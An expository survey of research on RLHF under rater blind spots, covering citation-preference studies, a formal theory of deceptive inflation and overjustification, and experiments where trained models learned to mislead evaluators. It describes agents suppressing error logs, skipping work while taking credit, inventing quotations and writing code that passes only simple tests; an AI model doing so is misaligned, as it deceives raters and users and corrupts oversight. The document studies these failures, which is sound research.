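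Precise detail is a better sign of accuracy when it comes from a search. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in Chatbot Arena both with and without web search, hiding the citations so that they wouldn't reveal which version was which. Neither version clearly won across the 544 comparisons, but users favoured the one with search on simple factual questions, which the researchers attributed to its exact dates, names and statistics. Those details came from web pages, so users were probably right to like them. But a model without search can produce an equally exact date without any source, and the two look the same on the screen.

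### Citations

Citations should solve this problem, because raters can follow them to the source. Miroyan and colleagues built Search Arena, a branch of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web, and collected 12,652 votes there between March and May 2025. Users asked whatever they wanted, and the two competing answers usually cited web pages.

The researchers then tested whether the content of the cited pages mattered. For about 800 conversations, they downloaded the pages and had a language model split each answer into claims and decide whether the cited page supported each claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They added these counts to the formula, also used in reward models, that converts a gap in score into a probability of winning. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between two otherwise equal answers, a lead of one unit on the study's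 scale in either type of citation raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

So users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Some of these citations were only tangentially related to the claim, and in others the model's inference went slightly beyond the source. A user would have to open the page to notice either problem. Miroyan and colleagues stress that the analysis is correlational. One possible explanation is that users liked broader coverage, since answers that cover more ground tend to have more citations of every kind. Even then, the analysis detected no penalty for irrelevant citations.

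The kind of source also had a small effect. Users favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia. These preferences don't necessarily show which sources users trust more, because in the losing answers that the researchers inspected, the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about recent events.

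Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, ran a similar comparison with scientists. In the first phase, 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training, asked questions about the scientific literature and voted on pairs of answers. The platform has since collected 20,832 votes in all. Its coefficients point in a different direction for bad citations:

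| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154 (counted together with contradicting ones) |
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Length | +0.334 | +0.141 |

As one would want from raters, the scientists rewarded citations that supported a claim and penalised those that didn't, while the number of citations hardly affected their judgments. However, Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, whereas Search Arena separated them. The combined coefficient would be negative even if scientists penalised contradicting citations severely and tolerated irrelevant ones.

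Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons and added a measure of citation diversity. The measure is entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Four citations to four different papers score 2, while three citations to one paper and one to another score about 0.8. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while one standard deviation more citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The effect of diversity is only just distinguishable from zero (the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 3.51).

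In votes from the same platform, Zhao and colleagues found a small positive effect of citation count, while Hou and colleagues found a negative one. The most likely reason is the diversity measure. An answer that cites each of four papers twice also scores 2, so when diversity is held constant, a higher count often means that the answer keeps citing the same papers. Scientists may see this repetition as clutter or padding. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the citations supported the claims, so their result can't confirm that scientists reward good support.

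Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of 169 comparisons, from ResearchQA, a project with PhD-level annotators. In this set they could also count mismatches, such as a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list. A rater can catch this sign of a made-up reference without opening any sources. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. None of the four AI judges they tested on the same pairs penalised mismatches to a comparable degree.

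### Why scientists and the public might differ

The obvious explanation for the gap between Search Arena and SciArena is expertise. SciArena's answers cite papers by author and year, and a scientist who works on the topic may know what "Li et al. 2025" is about and so notice when it is unrelated to the sentence that cites it. A member of the public can't do that with a link to an unfamiliar website. If this is right, the scientists were still using prior knowledge, but of sources rather than facts.

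Access to sources seems less likely to be the cause. Hou and colleagues point out that the annotators in both of their data sets could consult the cited papers, but Search Arena's users could also have opened the public web pages cited in its answers. The annotators may have been more likely to check the sources, because a scientist who has had an hour's training for a research project has more reason to do so than someone trying out a free chatbot.

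The questions also differed. Only 19% of requests on Search Arena were simple factual lookups, and many of the others asked for recommendations, analysis or creative writing. Someone planning a holiday may welcome a link to a page about the right town even if the page doesn't support the sentence that cites it. On SciArena, a third of the questions asked for explanations of concepts and a quarter asked about the state of research, and a citation that doesn't support its claim is a defect in answers to such questions.

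The two platforms also produced their answers differently. On SciArena, both models received the same 30 scientific passages, and the platform removed bold text, bullet points and other formatting. On Search Arena, each system did its own searching, so more citations could indicate a more thorough search. Perplexity's sonar-pro won 63.9% of the time in a version that retrieved more material and 57.6% in a version that retrieved less. Users who preferred more citations may therefore have been partly choosing answers based on better searches.

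Careless voting can't fully explain why Search Arena's users seem to like irrelevant citations. Three experts who reviewed 100 of Search Arena's comparisons agreed with the users 68% of the time when neither side called a tie, whereas on SciArena a second scientist agreed with the first 82% of the time. But random votes would pull every coefficient towards zero, so they would not turn a dislike of irrelevant citations into a liking for them.

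This data cannot separate expertise from the other explanations, because the scientists and the public never judged the same answers. An experiment could do so by giving both groups the same pairs of answers, providing working links to half of each group, and recording which links people opened. Someone would also need to read the cited pages, because both platforms used a language model to judge whether a citation supports a claim.

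Oliveira and colleagues' study gives a reason not to expect too much of expertise in general. The evaluators were academics who knew that the project was about errors, but they still tended to treat a large number of references as a sign of credibility. In the last round, the researchers asked the chatbots about things that did not exist, such as changes in a fictitious UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators objected.

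When asked about a fictitious summit on AI and democracy in Brussels, Gemini described the event and its outcomes, and cited credible sources on topics such a summit might have covered. An evaluator who opened the links would have found real documents from respectable organisations, and would have discovered the error only by noticing that none of them mentioned the summit.

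## What a learning algorithm infers from ratings made on partial information

A rater who gives a high score to a well-cited account of a summit that never took place presumably believes the summit happened. The training data contain the answer and the score but not the belief. A learning algorithm has to attribute the score to something about the answer, and standard RLHF does so as if the rater had seen everything that mattered. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences of this mistake under otherwise favourable conditions. It assumes an unlimited supply of comparisons and a single rater with stable values who can judge any outcome once he knows what it is, so any failure in its model comes from the rater's limited view.

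### From hidden outcomes to choices

The model represents everything that happens in an episode as a sequence of states, $\vec s$. For a chatbot, this could be an answer and the facts that make it right or wrong; for an agent, it could be every step it took. The return $G(\vec s)$ is the true value of the episode by the rater's own standards. The rater sees only an observation $\vec o = O(\vec s)$, such as the text of the answer or a log file, and different episodes can produce the same observation.

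From the observation the rater forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$, which gives a probability to each episode that might lie behind it. The probabilities have to sum to one but don't have to be sensible, so the model also covers a rater who trusts confident wording too much. Arranged with one row per observation and one column per episode, they form the belief matrix $\mathbf B$. Multiplying this matrix by the true returns gives the value that the rater expects behind each observation:

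$$(\mathbf B G)(\vec o) = \sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s)$$

If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a rater who thinks an answer has an 80% chance of being right values it at 0.8. He then chooses between two observations with probability

$$P(\vec o \succ \vec o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[(\mathbf B G)(\vec o) - (\mathbf B G)(\vec o')]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function that converts a gap in score into a probability in reward models. $\beta$ measures how consistently the rater picks the option he values more, and at $\beta = 0$ he picks at random. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ that penalises drift during training.

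Standard RLHF fits nearly the same formula, but with a value for the episode itself in place of the rater's expectation. With enough comparisons, the algorithm can estimate every choice probability precisely, and inverting $\sigma$ then gives the differences in value that the rater acted on. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect training, the algorithm arrives at

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = (\mathbf B G)(O(\vec s))$$

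The developer wanted a policy $\pi$ with a high $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$ over the episodes it produces, but training maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is the value an episode appears to have. Raising $J$ requires making good outcomes more likely, but a policy can raise $J_{\text{obs}}$ just by making raters believe that good outcomes occurred.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same problem because it fits the policy to the same choices. Those choices reflect the value raters believe each output has, so the trained policy's implicit reward is again $G_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues derive this from an existing theorem about inverse preference learning, a broader family of methods that includes DPO.

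### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model can answer a question in two ways. One answer is correct and plain, and the other is wrong and cites invented sources. The rater can't check either, and gives the plain answer a 60% chance of being right and the other an 80% chance.

| Answer | True value | Believed value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
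| Wrong, with invented citations | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

With $\beta = 5$, the rater picks the wrong answer with probability $\sigma(5 \times 0.2) = \sigma(1)$, or about 73%. If he knew the truth, he would pick the correct one more than 99% of the time. A reward model would learn to score the wrong answer one point higher, and optimization would amplify that advantage.

The rater's beliefs may be reasonable. Perhaps 80% of the answers with citations that he has seen were right, compared with 60% of those without. His ratings still reward the model for inventing sources when it has none. If the model did have a genuine source, a correct answer citing it would look the same to him as one with an invented source, and both would be rated 0.8. Which of the two the model learns to give could then depend on which is easier for it to produce.

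The last two columns of the table follow the formal definitions. The overestimation error is $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and the underestimation error is $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Averaging them over the episodes that a policy produces gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two ways in which a policy can fail compared with a truly optimal policy $\pi^*$:

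- Deceptive inflation: $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi^*)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$. Raters overestimate the policy more than they would the best one, and it scores better with them.
- Overjustification: $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi^*)$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi^*)$. Raters underestimate the policy less than they would the best one, but it is truly worse.

The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require intent to deceive, so it can apply to something as simple as a robot hand that hovers in front of a ball. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning. If the description takes the whole hour, the adviser understands the work better but has no time to help with the next step.

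In the illustration, always giving the wrong answer instead of the correct one raises average overestimation from 0 to 0.8 and apparent value from 0.6 to 0.8, which is deceptive inflation. It also lowers average underestimation from 0.4 to 0 and true value from 1 to 0, so it counts as overjustification too. That name fits badly here, since a model that invents citations is not explaining good work too thoroughly. The formal definition is broader than the student example suggests, because it also covers a policy that abandons good work that raters undervalue.

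### Why at least one of the two failures occurs

Lang and colleagues' main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. If one policy maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but is not truly optimal, and another is truly optimal but does not maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second.

The proof is mostly bookkeeping. A rater can't overestimate and underestimate the same episode, so $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$ for every episode. Averaging over the episodes of a policy gives

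$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

The policy that training selects has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger for the selected policy. The right side must be larger by the same amount, so $\bar E^+$ is higher or $\bar E^-$ is lower. A higher $\bar E^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower $\bar E^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

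In the example with citations, the left side rises from $-0.4$ to $0.8$. New overestimation contributes 0.8 of this 1.2 increase, and lost underestimation contributes 0.4. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse policy can look optimal only if the evaluation error shifts in its favour by at least as much as its true value falls short. Here the shift is 1.2 and the shortfall is 1.

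The argument can apply before training reaches the maximum, because the lemma behind the theorem covers any two policies where one looks better but is actually worse. The theorem describes what any failure must look like, but it doesn't estimate how often raters' beliefs cause failures or how much value those failures lose. Even a policy that raters badly misjudge can be the best available.

The same calculation works for measured error rates. If raters simply accept or reject outputs, $\bar E^+$ is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, and $\bar E^-$ is the share that are right but rejected. In the survey of Python programmers described earlier, people accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions and rejected about 26% of the correct ones. With equal numbers of each, $\bar E^+$ would be 0.255 and $\bar E^-$ about 0.13, and the programmers would accept 62% of the assertions although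 only 50% were correct. If a model trained on such judgements were still right half the time but had a higher acceptance rate, the whole gain would have to come from more accepted errors or fewer rejected correct assertions.

Raters can even underestimate the inferior policy that training selects. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the best of four actions looks identical to a disastrous one, so raters give both a low value. Training therefore selects a mediocre action that is slightly better than it looks.

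A different way of rating wouldn't always help either. Suppose a model can produce nothing, do careless work, or attempt careful work. Careful work is much more valuable, but the model occasionally runs out of time when attempting it and produces nothing. Careless and careful work look the same to the rater. If he prefers finished work to no output, training favours careless work, because the model always finishes it; if he prefers no output, training favours producing nothing. Lang and colleagues use an abstract example with this structure to show that sometimes no rule for choosing between observations would lead RLHF to the best policy.

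### Two software installations

Lang and colleagues describe two cases in which an agent installs software on a user's computer and the rater sees only a log of messages. In the first, the agent installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5.

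The agent can also add `2>/dev/null` to the installation command, which discards error messages. A success still appears in the log, but after a failure the log looks as if the agent stopped after installing the drivers. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so each one lowers the reward by an extra $r$.

Let $p_H$ be the rater's suspicion, on seeing a log that mentions only the drivers, that it hides a failed CUDA installation. He values this log at $1 - p_H(5+r)$. A log that shows the drivers and a failed installation is worth $-4$. Hiding failures therefore looks better whenever

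$$1 - p_H(5+r) > -4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the threshold is 83%. A rater who thinks such a log has an 80% chance of hiding a failure therefore still trains the agent to hide failures, because the 20% chance that it hides nothing leads him to rate it above an admitted failure. If he disliked concealment five times as much ($r = 5$), the threshold would still be 50%.

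Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, $r = 1$, and the rater's suspicion is 50%. Installing CUDA with normal logging then gives an average value of 3.5. Suppressing the errors gives a true average of 3 but appears to give 4.5, so training selects suppression. The overestimation error is the difference, 1.5.

A sufficiently suspicious rater would prevent this, but suspicion causes a different problem when CUDA is unlikely to install. If the chance of success is below one third, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. However, stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, while attempting the CUDA installation with errors suppressed leaves that log only if the attempt fails and otherwise shows a valuable success. The attempt therefore looks better than stopping at any level of suspicion, as long as success is possible.

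If suspicion is above the threshold, training selects an attempt with normal logging instead. With $r = 1$, a 10% chance of success and 90% suspicion, this attempt is worth $-2.5$ on average. Stopping is worth 1 but looks worth $-4.4$, because the rater suspects a hidden failure. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, only because the rater can see that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and no level of suspicion would have led standard RLHF to the right behaviour.

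In the second case, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A normal installation logs only errors, so a successful one leaves the same log as not trying. The option `--verbose` makes a success visible but gives the user a long log, which subtracts $r$ from the reward. A successful NumPy installation adds 5 to the reward, and a failed one subtracts 1.

Let $p_D$ be the rater's belief, on seeing a log that mentions only Python, that the agent also installed NumPy quietly. Let $p$ be the chance that an installation succeeds. When the normal installation is truly best, the behaviour that training selects depends on whether $p_D$ is above or below

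$$q = \frac{p(6-r) - 1}{5}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, this threshold is 30%. A normal installation adds 2 on average and a verbose one adds 1.5. Skipping NumPy adds nothing, but to the rater it looks worth $5p_D$. A rater whose trust exceeds 30% therefore trains the agent to skip NumPy and take credit for installing it. A less trusting rater trains it to produce long logs that the user doesn't want. The normal installation never gets the highest rating, because the rater can see when it fails but can't tell a success from skipping the work.

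Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training reward models on a simulated rater's choices and computing the best policy for each. In the CUDA case, the behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicts, and in the NumPy case only four combinations of settings disagreed with the formula. The simulated rater followed the model's own choice rule, so these results confirm the algebra but don't show that people behave this way. Others have tested that with reading-comprehension questions and programming problems.

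Training on the ratings may also select a policy that gives up value to influence what raters infer about its luck. In another example, some episodes start in a bad state that looks the same as a better one. A detour through the better state would add some real value but also reveal the bad start. If the start is bad enough, training selects a policy that skips the detour. Training can also select a policy that takes a detour that reduces value, when the start is good and the detour reveals it.

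### When the algorithm knows what raters believe

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF uses the wrong formula. If a developer knew the belief matrix $\mathbf B$, the algorithm could look for returns that explain the rater's choices given what he believed. Even with unlimited comparisons, though, it couldn't distinguish two sets of returns that imply the same believed values. Lang and colleagues prove that the returns $\tilde G$ consistent with the feedback are exactly those of the form

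$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

where $c$ is a constant. The set $\ker \mathbf B$ contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero under the rater's beliefs, for every observation. $\Gamma$ is the matrix that adds up the rewards of individual states into the return of an episode, so $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains every pattern of returns that fixed rewards for states can produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two sets the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the choices determine the returns up to a constant, and that is enough to find the best policy.

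In the CUDA case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and both versions are worth 10. If the rater considers them equally likely, his choices show only that their average is 10. Rewards of 0 for the normal version and 20 for the one with suppressed errors would fit his choices equally well, and an agent trained on those rewards would suppress errors.

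In the NumPy case, only one log is ambiguous. The algorithm can use the others to infer the penalty for a failed installation and the value of installing Python but failing to install NumPy, which together give the value of Python alone. If the rater's trust is 90% and his choices imply that the ambiguous log is worth 4.5 more than Python alone, NumPy must be worth $4.5/0.9 = 5$.

Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that knew the simulated rater's beliefs, with $r = 1$ throughout:

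| Task, chance of success | Rater's belief | Standard RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% suspicion | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors | Installs with normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% suspicion | Installs with normal logging | Stops after drivers | Stops after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% trust | Skips NumPy | Installs with normal logging | Installs with normal logging |
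| NumPy, 50% | 10% trust | Installs with long log | Installs with normal logging | Installs with normal logging |

Knowing the raters' beliefs helped in three of the four settings. The researchers attribute the success in the second row to luck, because the ambiguity remained and the algorithm could have inferred different returns. They also constructed a case in which some returns consistent with the feedback lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF does. A developer who knows the raters' beliefs therefore still has to check whether any ambiguity remains.

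Another of their theorems shows that when it is zero, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The size of the resulting error depends on the case. If a developer assumes 80% trust in the NumPy example when the true figure is 90%, the algorithm infers a value of about 5.6 instead of 5. If the developer assumes 20% when the true figure is 10%, it infers 2.5, half the true value. Both mistakes are ten percentage points, but the second matters more because the rater's choices contain less information about NumPy when he hardly believes that the agent installed it.

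The larger difficulty is obtaining $\mathbf B$. For a real coding task, the matrix would need a column for every possible course of events, and it would differ between raters. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't form beliefs about such long and detailed sequences, and suggest modelling what raters believe about the features they care about.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025) develop this suggestion in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe each episode $\xi$ by a list of feature strengths $\lambda(\xi)$, for example how simple a program is and whether it contains a security flaw. The rater's values are a list of weights $R$, one for each feature. The true value of an episode is the weighted sum $\langle \lambda(\xi), R\rangle$, but the rater gives an observation $o$ the value $\langle \epsilon(o), R\rangle$, where $\epsilon(o)$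 lists the feature strengths the rater believes are present. This model also covers a rater who sees the whole program but doesn't understand it, because $\epsilon$ can differ from $\lambda$ even when nothing is hidden.

In one example, programs have four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The rater sees four programs and misses the security flaw in one of them. Since he notices no security flaws, his ratings contain no information about how much he dislikes them. A learning algorithm could give security flaws a positive weight and still explain every rating.

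Adding one program in which the rater notices the flaw solves the problem. Suppose he rates that program $-2$ and rates an otherwise identical program, whose flaw he misses, $+1$. The algorithm can infer that a flaw is worth $-3$ to him and correct the second rating to $-2$. Ratings that contain mistakes can therefore be enough to recover what the rater wants.

The correction works only if the algorithm has data on which programs have flaws and which flaws the rater missed. A developer who could reliably supply this information might as well give it to the rater. The rater's weights are still useful, because the algorithm can apply them to many programs that nobody has rated.

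In general, the remaining ambiguity is $\Lambda(\ker \mathcal E \cap \mathcal V)$, where $\Lambda$ and $\mathcal E$ are the linear maps from feature weights to true values and believed values, and $\mathcal V$ is the set of weights the developer considers possible. The ambiguity vanishes if combinations of the rater's beliefs about the examples can reproduce the true features of every possible episode. Narrowing $\mathcal V$ can also remove it. In one example, a rater watches a robot hand press a button on a two-by-two grid, but sees it only from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. If the algorithm may assign different values to mirror-image positions, those values can cancel out in his ratings. The developer can remove the ambiguity without showing the rater anything more by assuming that he doesn't care about orientation.

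Lang and Forré prove that developers who can't specify a rater's features and beliefs exactly can use a richer model instead, provided it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building it from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, whose internal representations may already contain the concepts that people use. This is the most promising part of the theory for practical use, but also the least certain. It requires a linear translation from the AI model's concepts to the rater's that also preserves what the rater believes about each observation, and Lang and Forré ran no experiments to test whether one exists. Li and colleagues object that approaches based on rater beliefs have so far required someone to specify the belief states by hand, which doesn't work for agents on open-ended tasks.

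### Raters who know how the model behaves

The results so far depend on the rater's beliefs staying the same while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues also consider a rater who knows the exact policy, understands the environment and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. In that case $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi)$ for every policy, so no policy can look better on average than it is. Such a rater could work out the policy's average performance without seeing any output.

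In the citation example, the rater would know when a policy always invents its sources, and would rate its answers 0 instead of 0.8. In the CUDA case, he would judge the same log a failure if it came from an agent that always suppresses errors, and a sensible decision if it came from one that always stops after the drivers. He could still misjudge individual episodes, but his mistakes would cancel out across everything the policy does.

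Nobody has this knowledge, as Lang and colleagues point out. Training also changes the policy, so a rater's beliefs can be accurate when he gives his ratings and wrong once the model has learned from them. If 80% of answers with citations are right and training rewards citations, the model may add citations to more wrong answers until the figure no longer holds. New ratings would correct this only if raters found out that the figure had changed, and they can't find that out by reading answers whose errors they don't notice.

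Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study what raters believe about a model's abilities. In one example, a rater compares a clip of a car driving along the edge of a cliff with a clip of a car taking a longer, safer road. Neither car has an accident. The short route is better for a car that never makes mistakes, but a rater who prefers it may train a less capable car to drive off the cliff. The rater has seen everything that happened, unlike in the CUDA case, but is uncertain about what the trained car will do next. *RLHS* (2025) argues that this kind of uncertainty can also make RLHF go wrong, which is one reason to collect ratings after the consequences are known.

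Dandekar and colleagues assume that a rater judges an action by how well he expects the model to act afterwards. They prove that if his estimate of an action's value differs by $\delta$ from the value the ideal belief would give, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss could be up to ten times the error. The proof requires noise-free comparisons of single steps and a policy that matches all of them, so it doesn't directly apply to language models.

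They also ran simulations on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares, where the agent made a fixed share of its moves at random. When half the moves were random, the agent's average return was $-7.4$ if the simulated rater knew this and $-8.5$ if the rater assumed flawless play. With 10% random moves, however, the return was higher when the rater wrongly assumed flawless play (3.1) than when the rater knew the truth (1.5).

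Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs affect their ratings. They showed one group a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the rules and another group a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, where the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the car crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen it obey the rules ($p = 0.015$).

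The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group leaned further towards caution than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half, and neither group differed significantly from the third. Of the 259 participants, the analysis included 46 per group, and only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't infer a rater's beliefs from the rated material alone, because here those beliefs also depended on a separate video.

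Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of the current model's behaviour before and during the collection of ratings. They warn that selecting only flattering examples would manipulate the ratings. Representative examples should help most when raters can see what went wrong, as they can with a car crash. For invented citations or suppressed errors, someone with more information than the raters would also need to tell them which examples were bad.

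## Whether training on such ratings teaches models to mislead raters

Researchers can test whether training makes errors harder to spot only if they know which outputs are wrong when the raters don't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, therefore chose two tasks with a much stronger check than a person can do in a few minutes. They trained models on imperfect ratings and had people judge outputs from before and after training. People approved more of the outputs after training, but hardly any more were correct. Other researchers later found serious problems in the training code, and the two groups disagree about what the result means.

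### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. $R^*$ is whether an output is correct, $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of one person with limited time, and $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic score that training maximises, usually from a reward model. A policy can raise $R^{\text{train}}$ with tricks that work only on the reward model, such as barely readable text that scores well, but people will notice those at once. To mislead people, the policy has to learn something that also raises $R^{\text{human}}$, even though it never receives that reward during training.

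In earlier experiments, researchers had told models to deceive, trained them on examples of bad behaviour, or used rewards designed for exploitation. Wen and colleagues call the result "intended sophistry". They wanted to show "unintended sophistry", which arises from ordinary training without anyone aiming for it.

Their first task was reading comprehension, using a dataset called QuALITY. The model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and a question about it, and had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answer, and the other option was the most popular wrong one. The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, to imitate 531 sample answers with arguments. They then trained it separately against two reward models. One was specific to the task and trained on human judgements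 of arguments about such questions, and the other was general and trained on 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena.

For the second task, programming, Wen and colleagues trained Deepseek-Coder-7B on problems from the APPS benchmark, which come with 34 tests on average. A program counted as correct if it passed all of them. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they simulated raters. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was 1 for a program that passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' later verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness and 0.63 between evaluators.

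Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the arguments, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The researchers had hired 45 people for the arguments and 20 for the programs, but dropped those who did badly in a trial round, for instance by agreeing with whatever the model argued. So the remaining evaluators were probably more careful than typical raters, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

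The evaluators had all the information that mattered, but little time to use it. Readers had the whole passage, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read, but only three minutes to judge the output. Programmers could write tests and run the code, but had ten minutes for a difficult problem. Evaluators reported how confident they were that the output was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval. They did not know which model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

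### Approval rose and accuracy fell

Each evaluation used 250 questions. The false positive rates below come only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they measure how convincing the wrong outputs were, regardless of how many there were. All figures are percentages except the change in approval, which is in percentage points.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
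|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, more often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

These figures also show roughly which mistakes became more common. As in the survey of Python programmers, approval minus correctness is $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$. The error rate is $\bar E^+ + \bar E^-$, so the share of wrong but accepted outputs changes by

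$$\Delta \bar E^+ = \tfrac12\,(\Delta\text{approval} - \Delta\text{correctness} + \Delta\text{errors})$$

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), citing the study, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. Wrong answers that evaluators accepted therefore rose by 9.3 points as a share of all outputs, while correct answers that they rejected fell by 1.9 points. Wen and colleagues write that correctness barely changed in the other settings too. If it stayed level in programming, nearly all of the rise in approval there came from wrong programs that evaluators accepted. This closely resembles deceptive inflation, except that the comparison is with the model before training rather than with the best possible model.

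The task-specific result looks different. The error rate rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6, so evaluators must have rejected more correct answers as well as approved more wrong ones. Training had made the arguments a less reliable guide to which answers were correct.

Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% with the programming one, so a few gullible evaluators did not cause the result. The programming result is statistically the weakest (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for the other two) because only ten people took part. The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. The readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

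Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge outputs for 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the main experiment. So how much reinforcement learning makes wrong outputs more convincing depends on what it rewards. This is to be expected in reading comprehension, where the reward depended only on the chosen answer and not on the model's arguments for it. Evaluators often found those arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

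### What changed in the outputs

The reading model also invented evidence before training, but evaluators often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence fitted the argument. One question was about what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals. Before training, the model gave a vague argument for the wrong answer. After training, it supported the same answer with made-up quotations containing precise economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statement and statistics indicated that the answer was correct.

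The untrained model also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch. The trained model defended the same answer throughout. Sometimes it quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support its answer but didn't, so raters could not catch the mistake just by checking that the quotation was in the text.

In programming, wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model often passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the trained model's only 26.8%, but the evaluator caught the mistake in the untrained model's program. That program had a separate, clearly named function where the fault was easy to find, whereas the trained model's program was a tangle of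 loops and conditions. An evaluator who can't follow a program has to rely on tests, and the training reward had favoured programs that pass simple ones.

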